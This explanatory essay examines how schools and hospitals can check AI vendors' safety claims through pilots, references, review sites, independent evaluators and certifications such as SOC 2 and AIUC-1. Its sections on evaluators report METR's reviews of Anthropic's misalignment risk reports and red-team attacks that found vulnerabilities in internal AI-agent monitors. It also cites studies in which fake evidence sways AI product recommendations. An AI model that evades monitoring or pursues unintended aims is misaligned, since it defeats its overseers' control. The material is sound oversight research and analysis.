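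No single hospital could have confirmed the claim. It would have had to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe error, roughly as many as Pieces produced for all its customers in two months of 2023. At five minutes each, the checking would have taken one doctor about 14 years. Five minutes may be too little, since Clinical Trials Arena reported on a 2024 study in which a trained clinician needed 92 minutes on average to check one AI-written summary for every kind of inaccuracy. At that speed, checking all 300,000 would have taken 460,000 hours.

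But the hospitals could have found out whether the true rate was closer to the company's 2023 figure. If one summary in 1,000 contained a severe error, a check of 3,000 summaries would very probably have found at least one such error. The check would have taken 250 hours, or about 63 for each of the four hospitals.

The settlement helps buyers mainly with definitions. For five years, whenever Pieces advertises a metric for its AI's output, it must either explain what the metric means and how it is calculated, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. Definitions matter because a company that decides for itself what counts as "severe" can get almost any rate it likes. Pieces said it was working on a risk classification for hallucinations, which the industry still lacked.

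### Reference customers

A buyer that can't check enough outputs itself can ask organisations that already use the system. Vendors often offer a reference customer, an existing customer who will vouch for them. A reference customer is a signal in Spence's sense only if safe vendors can produce happy customers more easily than unsafe vendors can.

Suppose a serious incident hits 1% of a safe vendor's customers each year and 10% of an unsafe vendor's. Three customers picked at random would all report a year without incidents 97% of the time if the vendor was safe and 73% of the time if it was unsafe. A school that thought the two equally likely should therefore raise its estimate that the vendor is safe from 50% to only 57%. Safe vendors are about 1.3 times as likely as unsafe ones to pass this check, but in the earlier example they had to be five-thirds as likely to stay in a market where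 half the vendors were safe. Six random references, all clean, would be just enough to reach that ratio, and the school would need 31 to be 95% sure. A reported incident is far more informative than a clean reference, and if one of the three customers reports one, the school's estimate should fall to about 11%.

In practice the vendor picks the references. An unsafe vendor with 40 customers has about 36 who had no serious incident last year, so it can always find three to serve as references. The school learns nothing about safety from their praise, although it may learn whether the software is pleasant to use.

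*The Strategic Impact of References in Business Markets* (Godes, 2012) models a manufacturer that can commit to putting early customers in touch with later ones. A good manufacturer can prove its quality this way only by giving its early customers large discounts, so in the basic version of the model, good and bad manufacturers alike profit more by cultivating references. In a variant where chance affects what the manufacturer privately knows, good and bad manufacturers may behave differently.

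Experiments suggest that buyers don't discount references as heavily as this reasoning implies they should. Hada, Grewal and Lilien (2013), in *Purchasing Managers' Perceived Bias in Supplier-Selected Referrals*, found that more experienced purchasing managers saw less bias in supplier-chosen references. Experienced managers may be better at reading references, or they may just be used to them. Managers also saw less bias when an otherwise positive reference included something negative, which a vendor could exploit by picking a customer with a small complaint. Their results in *Supplier-selected referrals* (2014) imply that a supplier new to the buyer should pick a customer who will say only good things, while an existing supplier should pick a highly credible one, even if the praise is mixed. Neither study measured whether references led buyers to better products.

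The Pieces case shows two more reasons for caution. In the 2023 announcement, a senior doctor at Houston Methodist Sugar Land hospital praised the system and noted how few edits clinicians made to its summaries. A low edit rate may mean that the summaries were accurate or that busy doctors didn't read them closely. Customers may also have money at stake. Healthcare Innovation's *Children’s Health Among Participants in Pieces’ $25M Funding Round* (2024) reported that Children's Health, a Dallas health system that used the product, had invested in the company. The settlement now requires Pieces to disclose such arrangements when it presents endorsements.

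A buyer can get better references by choosing them itself. It can ask for a full customer list, including former customers, and call six at random. Schools and councils can also ask neighbouring schools and councils, which have little reason to flatter a vendor. There seems to be little research on how well such peer networks work in software buying.

### Review sites

Review sites collect opinions from far more customers than a buyer could telephone. Kargozari, Ding and Chen (2024), in *Empowering Consumer Decision*, analysed 49,998 reviews of business software on Capterra, Software Advice and GetApp. Reviewers had received an incentive, such as a small gift, for 65% of the reviews. The incentive barely changed the overall score, which averaged 4.47 out of 5 with one and 4.50 without. With averages this high, the scores do little to distinguish good products from very good ones. Reviewers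 also rated value for money, ease of use, features, customer support and how likely they were to recommend the product, but not safety.

Vendors influence who writes the reviews. Gartner Digital Markets' *About RaaS Self Service* describes a free campaign for vendors on these sites, in which the vendor contacts its customers and the site sends each reviewer a gift card. The vendor can leave out unhappy customers. In January 2026, G2, a competing review site, agreed to buy all three sites, which would bring nearly 6 million reviews under one owner (G2, 2026). G2 also sells software vendors information about likely buyers, and wants its data to be the main source for AI assistants that recommend software.

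### What companies do in practice

Companies do reject AI systems after trying them. S&P Global's *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025) surveyed 1,006 people in late 2024 and found that the share of companies abandoning most of their AI projects before full use had risen from 17% to 42% in a year. The average organisation scrapped 46% of its early trials. The investment firm Madrona's *Harnessing Enterprise Value* (2026) found that 83% of the enterprises it surveyed had put fewer than half of their AI pilots into full use over the previous 12 months, and only 1% had put more than three quarters into full use. The two surveys used different questions and respondents, so comparing them doesn't show a trend.

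These numbers are somewhat encouraging, because pilots would be useless as a check if they always ended in a purchase. But they don't show that buyers were catching unsafe systems. In S&P Global's survey, 29% of respondents named doubts about accuracy as an obstacle to AI projects, making it a leading concern, but the same share named budgets and nearly as many named resistance from staff or customers. Some projects seem to have failed because of poor planning, since companies that abandoned an above-average share had weighed fewer factors when choosing projects and were less likely to have considered compliance and risk.

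IDC (2026), a market research firm, adds that when companies stall after a successful pilot, it is often because their legal, compliance or IT security staff raise a problem the product was not designed to handle. These staff examined the product in other ways and caught a problem the pilot had missed, but a school has no such departments.

Many systems are also adopted without a pilot. In another S&P Global survey, of 589 people in autumn 2024, 26% were using AI built into software their employer already had, and 19% were using tools their employer had not approved. Nobody decided to buy AI in these cases, so there was no obvious time to test it.

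### Asking an AI assistant

A buyer without a legal or security department can now ask an AI assistant to read a vendor's contract, policies and test reports. This could make omissions easier to spot, because the assistant can list what such documents normally contain and what this vendor left out. It can also do the arithmetic on a claim like Pieces'.

No experiment seems to have measured whether non-expert buyers judge vendors' safety documents better with an AI assistant. The nearest is *Show me the evidence* (2026), in which 208 people judged factual claims with an AI's help and could open two documents with evidence about each claim. Most (64%) opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. The type of explanation the AI gave made no difference to how much they trusted it. These results suggest that a buyer should ask the assistant for the passage it relied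 on and then read it. But the vendor writes its own documents, and they can run to hundreds of pages.

False evidence can mislead AI assistants. In *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), researchers showed AI models fictional products whose descriptions cited invented clinical trials and fake dermatologist endorsements. These claims were so effective at winning recommendations that the researchers called for platforms to find ways to check them. If a school asks an assistant which of four homework apps is safest, the assistant may recommend the one with the most impressive description.

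How buyers word their questions to an AI model can affect its advice. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that models' tendency to favour sponsored products disappeared in all twelve models tested when the user added an instruction of about 30 tokens (words or parts of words). The paper identifies harmful sponsored products as an exception that still needs policymakers' attention, because teaching users to ask better questions doesn't solve it. Having an AI make the whole purchase doesn't stop sellers from knowing more about quality than buyers do. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), AI agents bought from better-informed AI sellers, and the market mostly broke down unless the sellers were liable for what they sold.

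AI may help more with checking outputs than with reading documents. An AI checker could compare 300,000 summaries with the patient records behind them and pass the suspicious ones to doctors. If it flagged 1%, doctors would have 3,000 to read, which would take 250 hours instead of 25,000. The hospital would still need to estimate how many severe errors the checker misses, which it could do by planting some. If the checker caught all of 300 planted errors, the hospital could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of errors like those. The hospital would know less about kinds of error it didn't plant, and a checker built on the same model as the product may miss the same errors the product makes. The hospital would also need enough old records to generate 300,000 summaries, or would have to buy the tool first and check summaries while using it.

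### Claims that a buyer can check alone

Buyers can verify a vendor's claim themselves when their staff can recognise a failure from the output and failures are common enough to appear in a few hundred or a few thousand outputs. Most claims about errors in marking, translation, summaries and routine advice meet both conditions. If a vendor claims that failures are as rare as one in 100,000, staff working alone can catch a gross exaggeration but can't confirm the claim.

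Some fairness claims are easier to check than they look. A school that hires four teachers a year has too little data to measure its recruitment tool's record, but it can run 300 old applications through the tool twice, changing only the name and other signs of the applicant's sex the second time. If the shortlist changes, the tool is treating men and women differently. If it doesn't, the tool may still be unfair in subtler ways, such as marking down career breaks.

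When teachers test whether a chatbot resists misuse, one dangerous answer is enough to reject it, but finding none is much weaker evidence of safety than the rule of three implies. The rule applies only if later cases resemble the sample, and a determined pupil will look for cases the teachers missed.

Buyers can learn almost nothing about data security or the vendor's own conduct from a pilot, so they have to rely on documents. For data security, many business customers require a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines a company's controls over data and security.

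## The view that independent evaluators can check for the buyer

A third-party evaluator is an organisation other than the vendor or buyer that tests a system or checks a vendor's safety claims and reports what it finds. It might be able to check the claims that a pilot leaves open, because it can hire specialists a school could not afford and do the work once for all buyers. Checking the 300,000 summaries, which no single Texas hospital could have managed, would still take 25,000 hours, but if 400 hospitals shared the work, each would pay for about 63 hours.

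*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for independent evaluators. Some of its 48 authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and would benefit if demand grew. Their economic argument starts from Akerlof's problem. If an audit shows buyers which developers are careful and which are careless, the careful ones can use it to win business. Companies and government agencies could also rely on one shared assessment instead of each doing its own, which would most help the buyers with the least expertise.

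### What an audit would cover

Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. They want auditors to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended behaviour, including errors that harm users; theft of models or user data; and social effects, such as addiction to AI. The list covers most of what a school would worry about, although fairness between groups is not a separate category.

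The auditors would examine the whole company as well as its products. A developer may use a dangerous model internally that it never sells, or its managers may press the safety team to sign off early so that a product ships on time. Nobody could discover either by testing the chatbot.

To check a vendor's safety claims, auditors need non-public information, including the exact conditions of each test and any results the company softened or withheld. Companies have good reasons to keep some details private, because a full account of a model's safeguards would help people break them. Auditors would therefore examine the model's internal workings, training process and governance records, and interview staff, sometimes on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. They would then publish their conclusions. This access is meant to close the gap that let Volkswagen fool its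 regulators.

Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues say that companies change their models and software so often that a correct conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, so that the finding lapses when those conditions change.

### Four levels of assurance

A reader also needs to know how thorough the audit was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on the company's word. The table shows the most a reader could conclude from a clean audit at each level.

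| Level | How the auditor works | What a reader could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and looks mainly at particular systems | These systems have the stated properties, if the company's information was accurate and complete |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the company | The company's practices broadly match its claims, unless it misled the auditor |
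| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted and verifies more claims directly | The same, with less room for error or deception |
| AAL-4 | Verifies enough to rule out significant deception | The claims hold even if the company wanted to mislead the auditor |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. They recommend it as a starting point for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet. Until AAL-4 is feasible, readers have to assume that the company did not set out to deceive its auditor, and that assumption would be wrong for a company that cheated as Volkswagen did on emissions tests.

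A bespoke evaluation also differs from a certification, in which an outside body states that a vendor or product meets a written standard. Evaluators choose questions to suit the system, and they report how confident they are and why. Their reports are more informative than a certificate. A pass-or-fail verdict would have left out most of what outside reviewers found at Anthropic in 2026. But the reports are harder to use, because two evaluators may have asked different questions. Certificates against the same standard mean roughly the same thing, so a school can compare the vendors that hold them.

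### What METR found at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, also reviews Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. Anthropic's August 2026 report covers its models as of 15 July and focuses on catastrophic risks, including misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its makers did not intend.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic, as their best guess, that the risk was low. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, and they gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and the training meant to give its models the right aims. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

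A customer who heard only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss the most important limits of that agreement. If a model is safe because it is not yet capable of serious harm, the reassurance weakens as models improve. The review appeared on 20 October and described models more than three months old, and METR had already published its evaluation of a newer one, Claude Opus 5.5, in September. A verdict of low risk is also weak evidence of safety if the method would reach it almost as often when the risk was high.

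Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its report, and these led METR, one of the reviewers, to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even an expert who read only the public version would have been too optimistic about the monitoring.

Other reviews found specific faults. Anthropic's February 2026 report also assessed the risk that AI systems would take over AI research and speed it up dangerously. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, which rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The reviewers had also read five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version and asked the company more than two dozen questions. On the August report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed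 that catastrophic risk was low, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Evaluators have also found weaknesses quickly by attacking a company's defences. METR reported in March that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee reported similar results after three weeks at OpenAI.

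Experts with access can check things that buyers can't. Within weeks, they found weaknesses that the companies had missed, and they could tell when a conclusion went beyond its evidence. But they could not confirm that a model was free of misalignment, for much the same reason that a teacher cannot confirm that a chatbot resists every trick. Part of the obstacle is that nobody, including the company, knows how to measure misalignment reliably.

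Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doubts that verification is the right aim yet. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI companies' claims about losing control of their models are too "high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove. Cotra would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence, as scientists do. This objection applies much less to the claims that hospitals and schools usually hear. A claim such as "Fewer than one note in 1,000 contains a false statement" is precise enough to check, and an evaluator needs only doctors, patient records and time to check it. METR, however, works mainly on catastrophic risks, where claims are hardest to verify.

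### Evaluators inside the company

On 15 October 2026, five days before the misalignment review appeared, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, so that evaluators would understand its systems almost as well as the company does. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six-person team received company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools. Anthropic said it was also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

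The rules on publication matter most to outsiders. METR wrote its misalignment review before the new terms, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to its feedback, none of which affected the conclusions. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company cannot block publication under the new arrangement. It can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

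METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, shows how much that power can matter. The evaluators had unusually deep access and could freely publish their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative because, it said, the details could help other AI developers move faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence was ambiguous anyway, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

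The lightweight October review thus appeared without redactions, while the deeper November study had its best evidence removed. An evaluator that sees more secrets will often be able to publish less of its reasoning. This matters even to a school that could not have interpreted the evidence, because other experts could have, and their criticism is one of the few ways for a non-expert to learn whether an evaluator is any good. Cotra similarly argues that if evaluators publish only a verdict, outsiders can't tell whether they investigated well, and companies can more easily get away with choosing friendly ones.

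A harsher critic, Gyges (2026), thinks the arrangement could not work even with full publication. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* responds to a September essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges answers that METR has too few staff, is not meaningfully independent and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it had to meet the independence rules for accountants.

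The objection about authority seems right. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisors, but METR evaluates a company only with that company's permission. Still, an evaluator without authority can embarrass a company, as METR's verdict on the August report presumably did. If a company ended the arrangement after a critical report, customers and journalists would also see that and could draw their own conclusions. The objection about social ties is harder to answer, because the people who understand frontier models best have mostly worked alongside the people who build them.

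### Who pays the evaluator

METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. An evaluator with that much money does not depend on any one company's fee, but it still needs companies to give it access. Few other evaluators will raise that much, and they will still need someone to fund them.

Customers are unlikely to pay for an independent evaluation. Suppose an evaluation costs $200,000 and each of 400 schools would gain $1,000 from the result. Together the schools would gain twice what the evaluation costs, but none would pay for it alone, and each would prefer to read a report the others had bought. The vendor can solve this problem by commissioning the evaluation and adding $500 to every school's price, but then the vendor is the evaluator's client.

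This can make a favourable report much less informative even if every evaluator is honest. In the earlier example, half the vendors are safe, and 90% of safe vendors and 30% of unsafe ones display a badge. Buyers who see the badge offer 80, which is enough to keep safe vendors in the market. Suppose the badge is instead an evaluator's pass, and each vendor can hire up to three evaluators in turn and publish only a favourable report. Nearly every safe vendor will get a pass, but so will 66% of unsafe vendors, since their chance of failing three times in a row is 0.7³, or 34%. The buyer's confidence after seeing a pass falls from 75% to 60% and the offer falls to about 68, so safe vendors leave. The problem would be worse if evaluators favoured vendors in the hope of repeat business.

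The best evidence on how to fix this comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year field experiment there, published as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They found that auditors under the existing system routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher.

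The researchers changed the auditors' incentives for one group of plants. They assigned auditors at random, so a plant could not shop for a lenient one. They paid the auditors from a central pool, so an auditor did not lose income by reporting bad news. They also arranged back-checks, in which someone else repeated some measurements, so an auditor who invented a reading risked discovery. These auditors reported more truthfully and falsely passed far fewer plants. The plants then reduced their pollution, which suggests that honest auditing can improve the product as well as the information about it.

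The researchers introduced these changes as a package, so we can't tell from the overall result how much each contributed. The package also fixed a specific problem, which was that Gujarat's auditors could measure smoke correctly but had reasons not to. A new incentive would not help an AI evaluator who does not know how to measure misalignment. Back-checking a smoke measurement is also easier than back-checking a judgment about risk, because a second auditor can repeat the measurement, while two careful experts may interpret the same ambiguous evidence differently. The comparison with Gujarat is close for error rates in a note-taking tool, because a second team could score the same notes, and a company that chose its own auditors would have the same temptations as the plants.

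### A clearinghouse for AI auditors

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), proposes something similar for AI. They point out that car buyers don't rely on manufacturers' own crash tests and drug companies can't certify their own medicines, but AI companies either evaluate their own systems or choose who does. They want the US government to set up a clearinghouse that would accredit auditors against minimum standards and assign them to audits. AI companies that opted in would pay fees to finance the auditors. This would reproduce two parts of the Gujarat package, neutral assignment and payment at arm's length. Brundage and colleagues propose the nearest equivalent to back-checks, an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw a bad auditor's accreditation. It would be modelled on the American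 body that oversees company accountants.

One weakness is that a careless AI developer could decline an audit, which the plants in Gujarat could not do, and its customers might not notice. Brundage and colleagues warn that if only some companies take part, the responsible ones bear the costs while the worst risks go unexamined. Large customers could reduce the problem by refusing to buy from companies that stay out, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to write audits into their purchasing rules.

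Neutral assignment also has drawbacks. A Gujarat auditor needed a few standard instruments, while an AI evaluator may need months to learn how one company's systems work. A clearinghouse would waste that knowledge if it rotated evaluators often, but rotating them rarely would let them grow close to the company. Companies may also refuse to show trade secrets to a team they did not choose. Evaluators do attract attackers. METR disclosed in August that someone had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models and that attackers had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

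The proposal also relies on the government that would run it. Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies and exposed them to more partisan influence. They therefore want private auditors to do the evaluating and the government to oversee them. But a politicised agency could still influence the results if it chose the auditors. The government's own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has run useful tests. Brundage and colleagues report that CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, found problems before release that developers then fixed. But if Garcia and Siegel Singh are right about federal agencies, buyers will have less reason to trust a favourable result from CAISI, particularly for a company on good terms with the administration.

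### What the rules require

On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump (Arnold & Porter, 2026, *What's In A Name?*). The White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for internal controls, which those auditors might use, are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the hiring deadline.

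How much buyers gain will depend on how strictly the companies interpret independence. Under Anthropic's published criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. A team that works in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's equipment arguably already strains the requirement of operational independence, and another company could adopt weaker criteria.

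State laws are binding but mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Customers still can't check whether a developer follows the framework it publishes.

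Illinois goes further with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits start in 2028. These developers won't be able to stay silent as they could under an opt-in scheme, but the law will help buyers only if the auditors are competent and the developers can't shop for lenient ones.

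### What a school can use

Nearly all of this concerns the companies that build the largest models, but schools usually buy from other companies. A homework app's vendor typically rents a model and adds its own instructions, data storage and screens. Brundage and colleagues leave such companies out of their proposal. They argue that auditing the big developers improves everything built on their models, and that no audit of the app would be fully credible unless someone had also audited the underlying model. A school therefore needs a good report on the model, but the app may still leak pupils' messages or switch off a safeguard.

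The school should first ask the vendor which model and version the app uses and whether it will tell the school when either changes. An evaluation of last year's model may have little bearing on this year's app. The school can then look up what the evaluators were asked. Anthropic's August report covers misalignment, runaway AI research, and chemical and biological weapons, so METR's agreement that the risk was low gives a school no information about false statements in homework help. The report also covers some models that weren't on sale.

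Understanding the terms of an evaluation takes much less expertise than understanding its evidence. METR states near the top of each review whether the company could veto or redact it, and a head teacher can understand that paragraph as well as an engineer can. The reason behind a conclusion is also easier to understand than the evidence. "Low risk because the safeguards held up against attack" is a better reason to buy than "low risk because the model isn't capable enough to be dangerous", since the next version may be more capable.

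If the vendor commissioned an evaluation of the app itself, the most useful question is whether it commissioned any others that it did not publish. The vendor can lie, but that would be a specific false statement that a former evaluator could expose. The school should also ask for the whole report, because a vendor can quote one favorable sentence from a critical report. Schools that use the same app could commission an evaluation together, so that the evaluator would work for them.

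Most small vendors will have no evaluation to show, and for now that is only weak evidence that they are unsafe. Suppose 5% of safe vendors and 1% of unsafe ones have a published independent evaluation. A school that starts out thinking a vendor is equally likely to be safe or unsafe should raise its estimate that the vendor is safe from 50% to 83% if it finds an evaluation, but lower it only to 49% if it finds none.

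## The view that certificates can stand in for the buyer's judgement

The best argument for certification comes from the UL mark on electrical goods. UL, which began in the 1890s as Underwriters Laboratories, tests samples of a toaster against a published standard, then sends inspectors to the factory to check that the maker hasn't switched to cheaper wiring. A shopper who knows nothing about electrical safety can choose safely by looking for the mark.

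A mark like that for AI would spare a school the 3,000 test outputs, the phone calls to other schools and the long evaluation report. The school could buy only products with the mark, and an administrator who knew nothing about AI could enforce that rule. A vendor that failed the test would have to improve its product or lose every customer who insisted on the mark.

UL has an easier job than AI certifiers in some ways. Toasters hurt people in a few well-known ways, which are the same in every kitchen, and engineers can measure heat and current. A toaster also doesn't change after it leaves the factory. And UL tests the toaster itself, whereas most certificates that AI vendors show their customers assess the company.

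### What SOC 2, ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 examine

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the criteria for SOC 2, and independent accounting firms issue the reports. The vendor describes its own system and lists its controls, such as a rule that employees' passwords are cancelled the day they leave. The auditor tests those controls and writes up the results. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type II report covers whether they worked over a period of months. Business customers usually expect a new report every year.

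A SOC 2 report is not a certification, as Journal of Accountancy's *The Risks of Quick-Turn SOC Engagements and What CPAs Should Know* (2026) notes. The auditor gives an opinion on the controls that the vendor listed and can note exceptions. A careful customer would read those exceptions, though many customers treat the report as a pass. The report is useful evidence about data security, but the auditor doesn't test the chatbot's responses.

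ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, sets out how a company should manage AI. The company has to assess the risks of its systems, make named people responsible for them and keep improving its procedures. Private certification firms audit companies against the standard and issue certificates that last three years, with a check each year. An auditor may confirm that the vendor has a procedure for testing its model, but doesn't run the tests. The certificate is still relevant to promises about the company's own conduct, which a buyer can't check by running a pilot.

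AIUC-1 is the newest of the three and the closest to UL's approach. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American startup, created it and also works on insurance for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for their users. An auditor reviews the vendor's controls, and testers attack the product, for example by trying to make it leak data or give harmful answers. The AICPA is running a pilot with AIUC and expects a full launch in 2027. That could make AIUC-1 as familiar to business customers as SOC 2 is now.

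| Document | What the assessor examines | Who issues it | Renewal | Tests of the AI's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | The vendor's controls over data and security | An accounting firm, using the AICPA's criteria | Usually every year | None |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The vendor's procedures for managing AI | A private certification firm | Every three years, with a yearly check | None |
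| AIUC-1 certificate | The vendor's controls and the product | AIUC, after an auditor's review | Every year, with new tests each quarter | Yes |

A vendor with a SOC 2 report and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can truthfully say that outsiders have examined it, even if no outsider has checked what its homework app tells a fourteen-year-old.

### Strict and lax certifiers

Suppose that half of vendors are safe, that they all apply to the same certifier, and that 95% of the safe ones pass. If the certifier also passes 80% of the unsafe ones, a buyer who sees the certificate should put the chance that the vendor is safe at only 54%, up from 50%. If the certifier passes 10% of the unsafe ones, the chance rises to about 90%.

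With the values from the earlier examples, buyers would offer about 63 for a system with the lax certificate and 92 for one with the strict certificate. Safe vendors, whose costs are 70, can sell only at the higher price. If we leave out the certifier's fee, safe vendors can stay in the market as long as the certifier passes no more than 57% of unsafe vendors.

Even a lax certificate can help a buyer rule vendors out. A vendor that applied to the lax certifier and failed has only a 20% chance of being safe, so a missing certificate can be much stronger evidence of a problem than a certificate is of safety. A school could reasonably reject vendors that lack a SOC 2 report while giving little weight to the report when a vendor has one. The warning is weaker for a small vendor, which may lack a report because of the cost.

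As with any badge, a buyer needs to know what share of unsafe vendors get the certificate, but certifiers don't publish this figure and may not know it. A buyer might look at the overall pass rate instead. In this example the lax certifier passes 87.5% of applicants and the strict one 52.5%, so the pass rate seems like an easy way to tell them apart.

But vendors decide where to apply. If nine in ten unsafe vendors expect to fail the strict test and don't apply, the strict certifier receives applications from 50 safe and 5 unsafe vendors out of every 100. It passes 48 of the 55, or 87%, almost the same as the lax certifier's rate. Its certificate is now even more reliable, since about 99% of the vendors that hold it are safe, but a buyer comparing pass rates would see almost no difference between the two certifiers.

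### TRUSTe and BBBOnLine

One way to judge a certifier is to examine the companies it has passed rather than its procedures. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) does this for TRUSTe, the best known of the organisations whose privacy seals websites displayed to reassure visitors. Microsoft and eBay both showed its seal.

Edelman judged the quality of websites using data from SiteAdvisor, whose software visited sites automatically. The software entered a different email address in each sign-up form and counted the resulting junk mail, and it installed programs from the sites on test machines to look for spyware. In a sample of about half a million popular sites, 924 had TRUSTe certificates. Of those, 5.4% were untrustworthy according to SiteAdvisor's data, compared with 2.5% of the other sites. The gap remained when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity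 and type, and when he compared only sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms.

The seal appeared on 0.38% of the untrustworthy sites and 0.17% of the trustworthy ones. Since untrustworthy sites were more than twice as likely to have it, a visitor who saw the seal should have become slightly more wary. Most sites with the seal were still trustworthy. One that wasn't, Maxmoolah, offered "free" gifts, and after a tester gave it an email address, that address received 485 emails a week.

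TRUSTe (2006) replied to an early version of the study that its certification process was rigorous, with 12% of applicants failing on average and every site having to make changes before it got a certificate. TRUSTe also objected to the study's use of SiteAdvisor as a benchmark, saying SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy. Of the four bad sites Edelman had named, two had left the program, and TRUSTe said a third had been on its member list only because of a database error.

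The 12% figure doesn't settle much, because either the strict or the lax certifier in the example above could report it. The objection to the yardstick is better, because TRUSTe checked whether a site disclosed its privacy policy and kept to it, and a site could do both while sending hundreds of emails a week. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, as he disclosed. But he argues that visitors took the seal as a general sign of an honest business, so SiteAdvisor's tests were closer to what they cared about. He adds in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that Maxmoolah had kept its certificate for at least 13 months, and that some of the mistaken listings had lasted 17 months or longer.

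A non-expert could have used TRUSTe's enforcement record as a clue. By its own account, TRUSTe had revoked two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change its practices. TRUSTe replied that complaints had led to severe sanctions, including the public expulsion of Gratis Internet, which sold the personal details of 7.2 million users. According to Edelman, TRUSTe had investigated Gratis after complaints in 2004 and cleared it.

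BBBOnLine, a rival scheme, was stricter than TRUSTe, which relied mainly on applicants' own assessments. BBBOnLine examined applicants in detail and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record on complaints. Only three of the 287 BBBOnLine-certified sites in the sample, about 1%, were untrustworthy, but with numbers this small, the difference from other sites could be due to chance. When Edelman looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, the estimate for BBBOnLine turned negative, though this could also be due to chance. His study is good evidence that a lax seal can be worse than none, but weaker evidence that a strict one helps.

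The two schemes charged similar fees, up to $7,999 a year for TRUSTe and $7,000 for BBBOnLine, so buyers couldn't tell from the price which was stricter. BBBOnLine's strictness didn't bring it much business. It had a backlog of applications and issued only 631 certificates before closing its privacy program to new applicants. TRUSTe, which was paid only by sites it passed, had about 1,550 members in January 2006.

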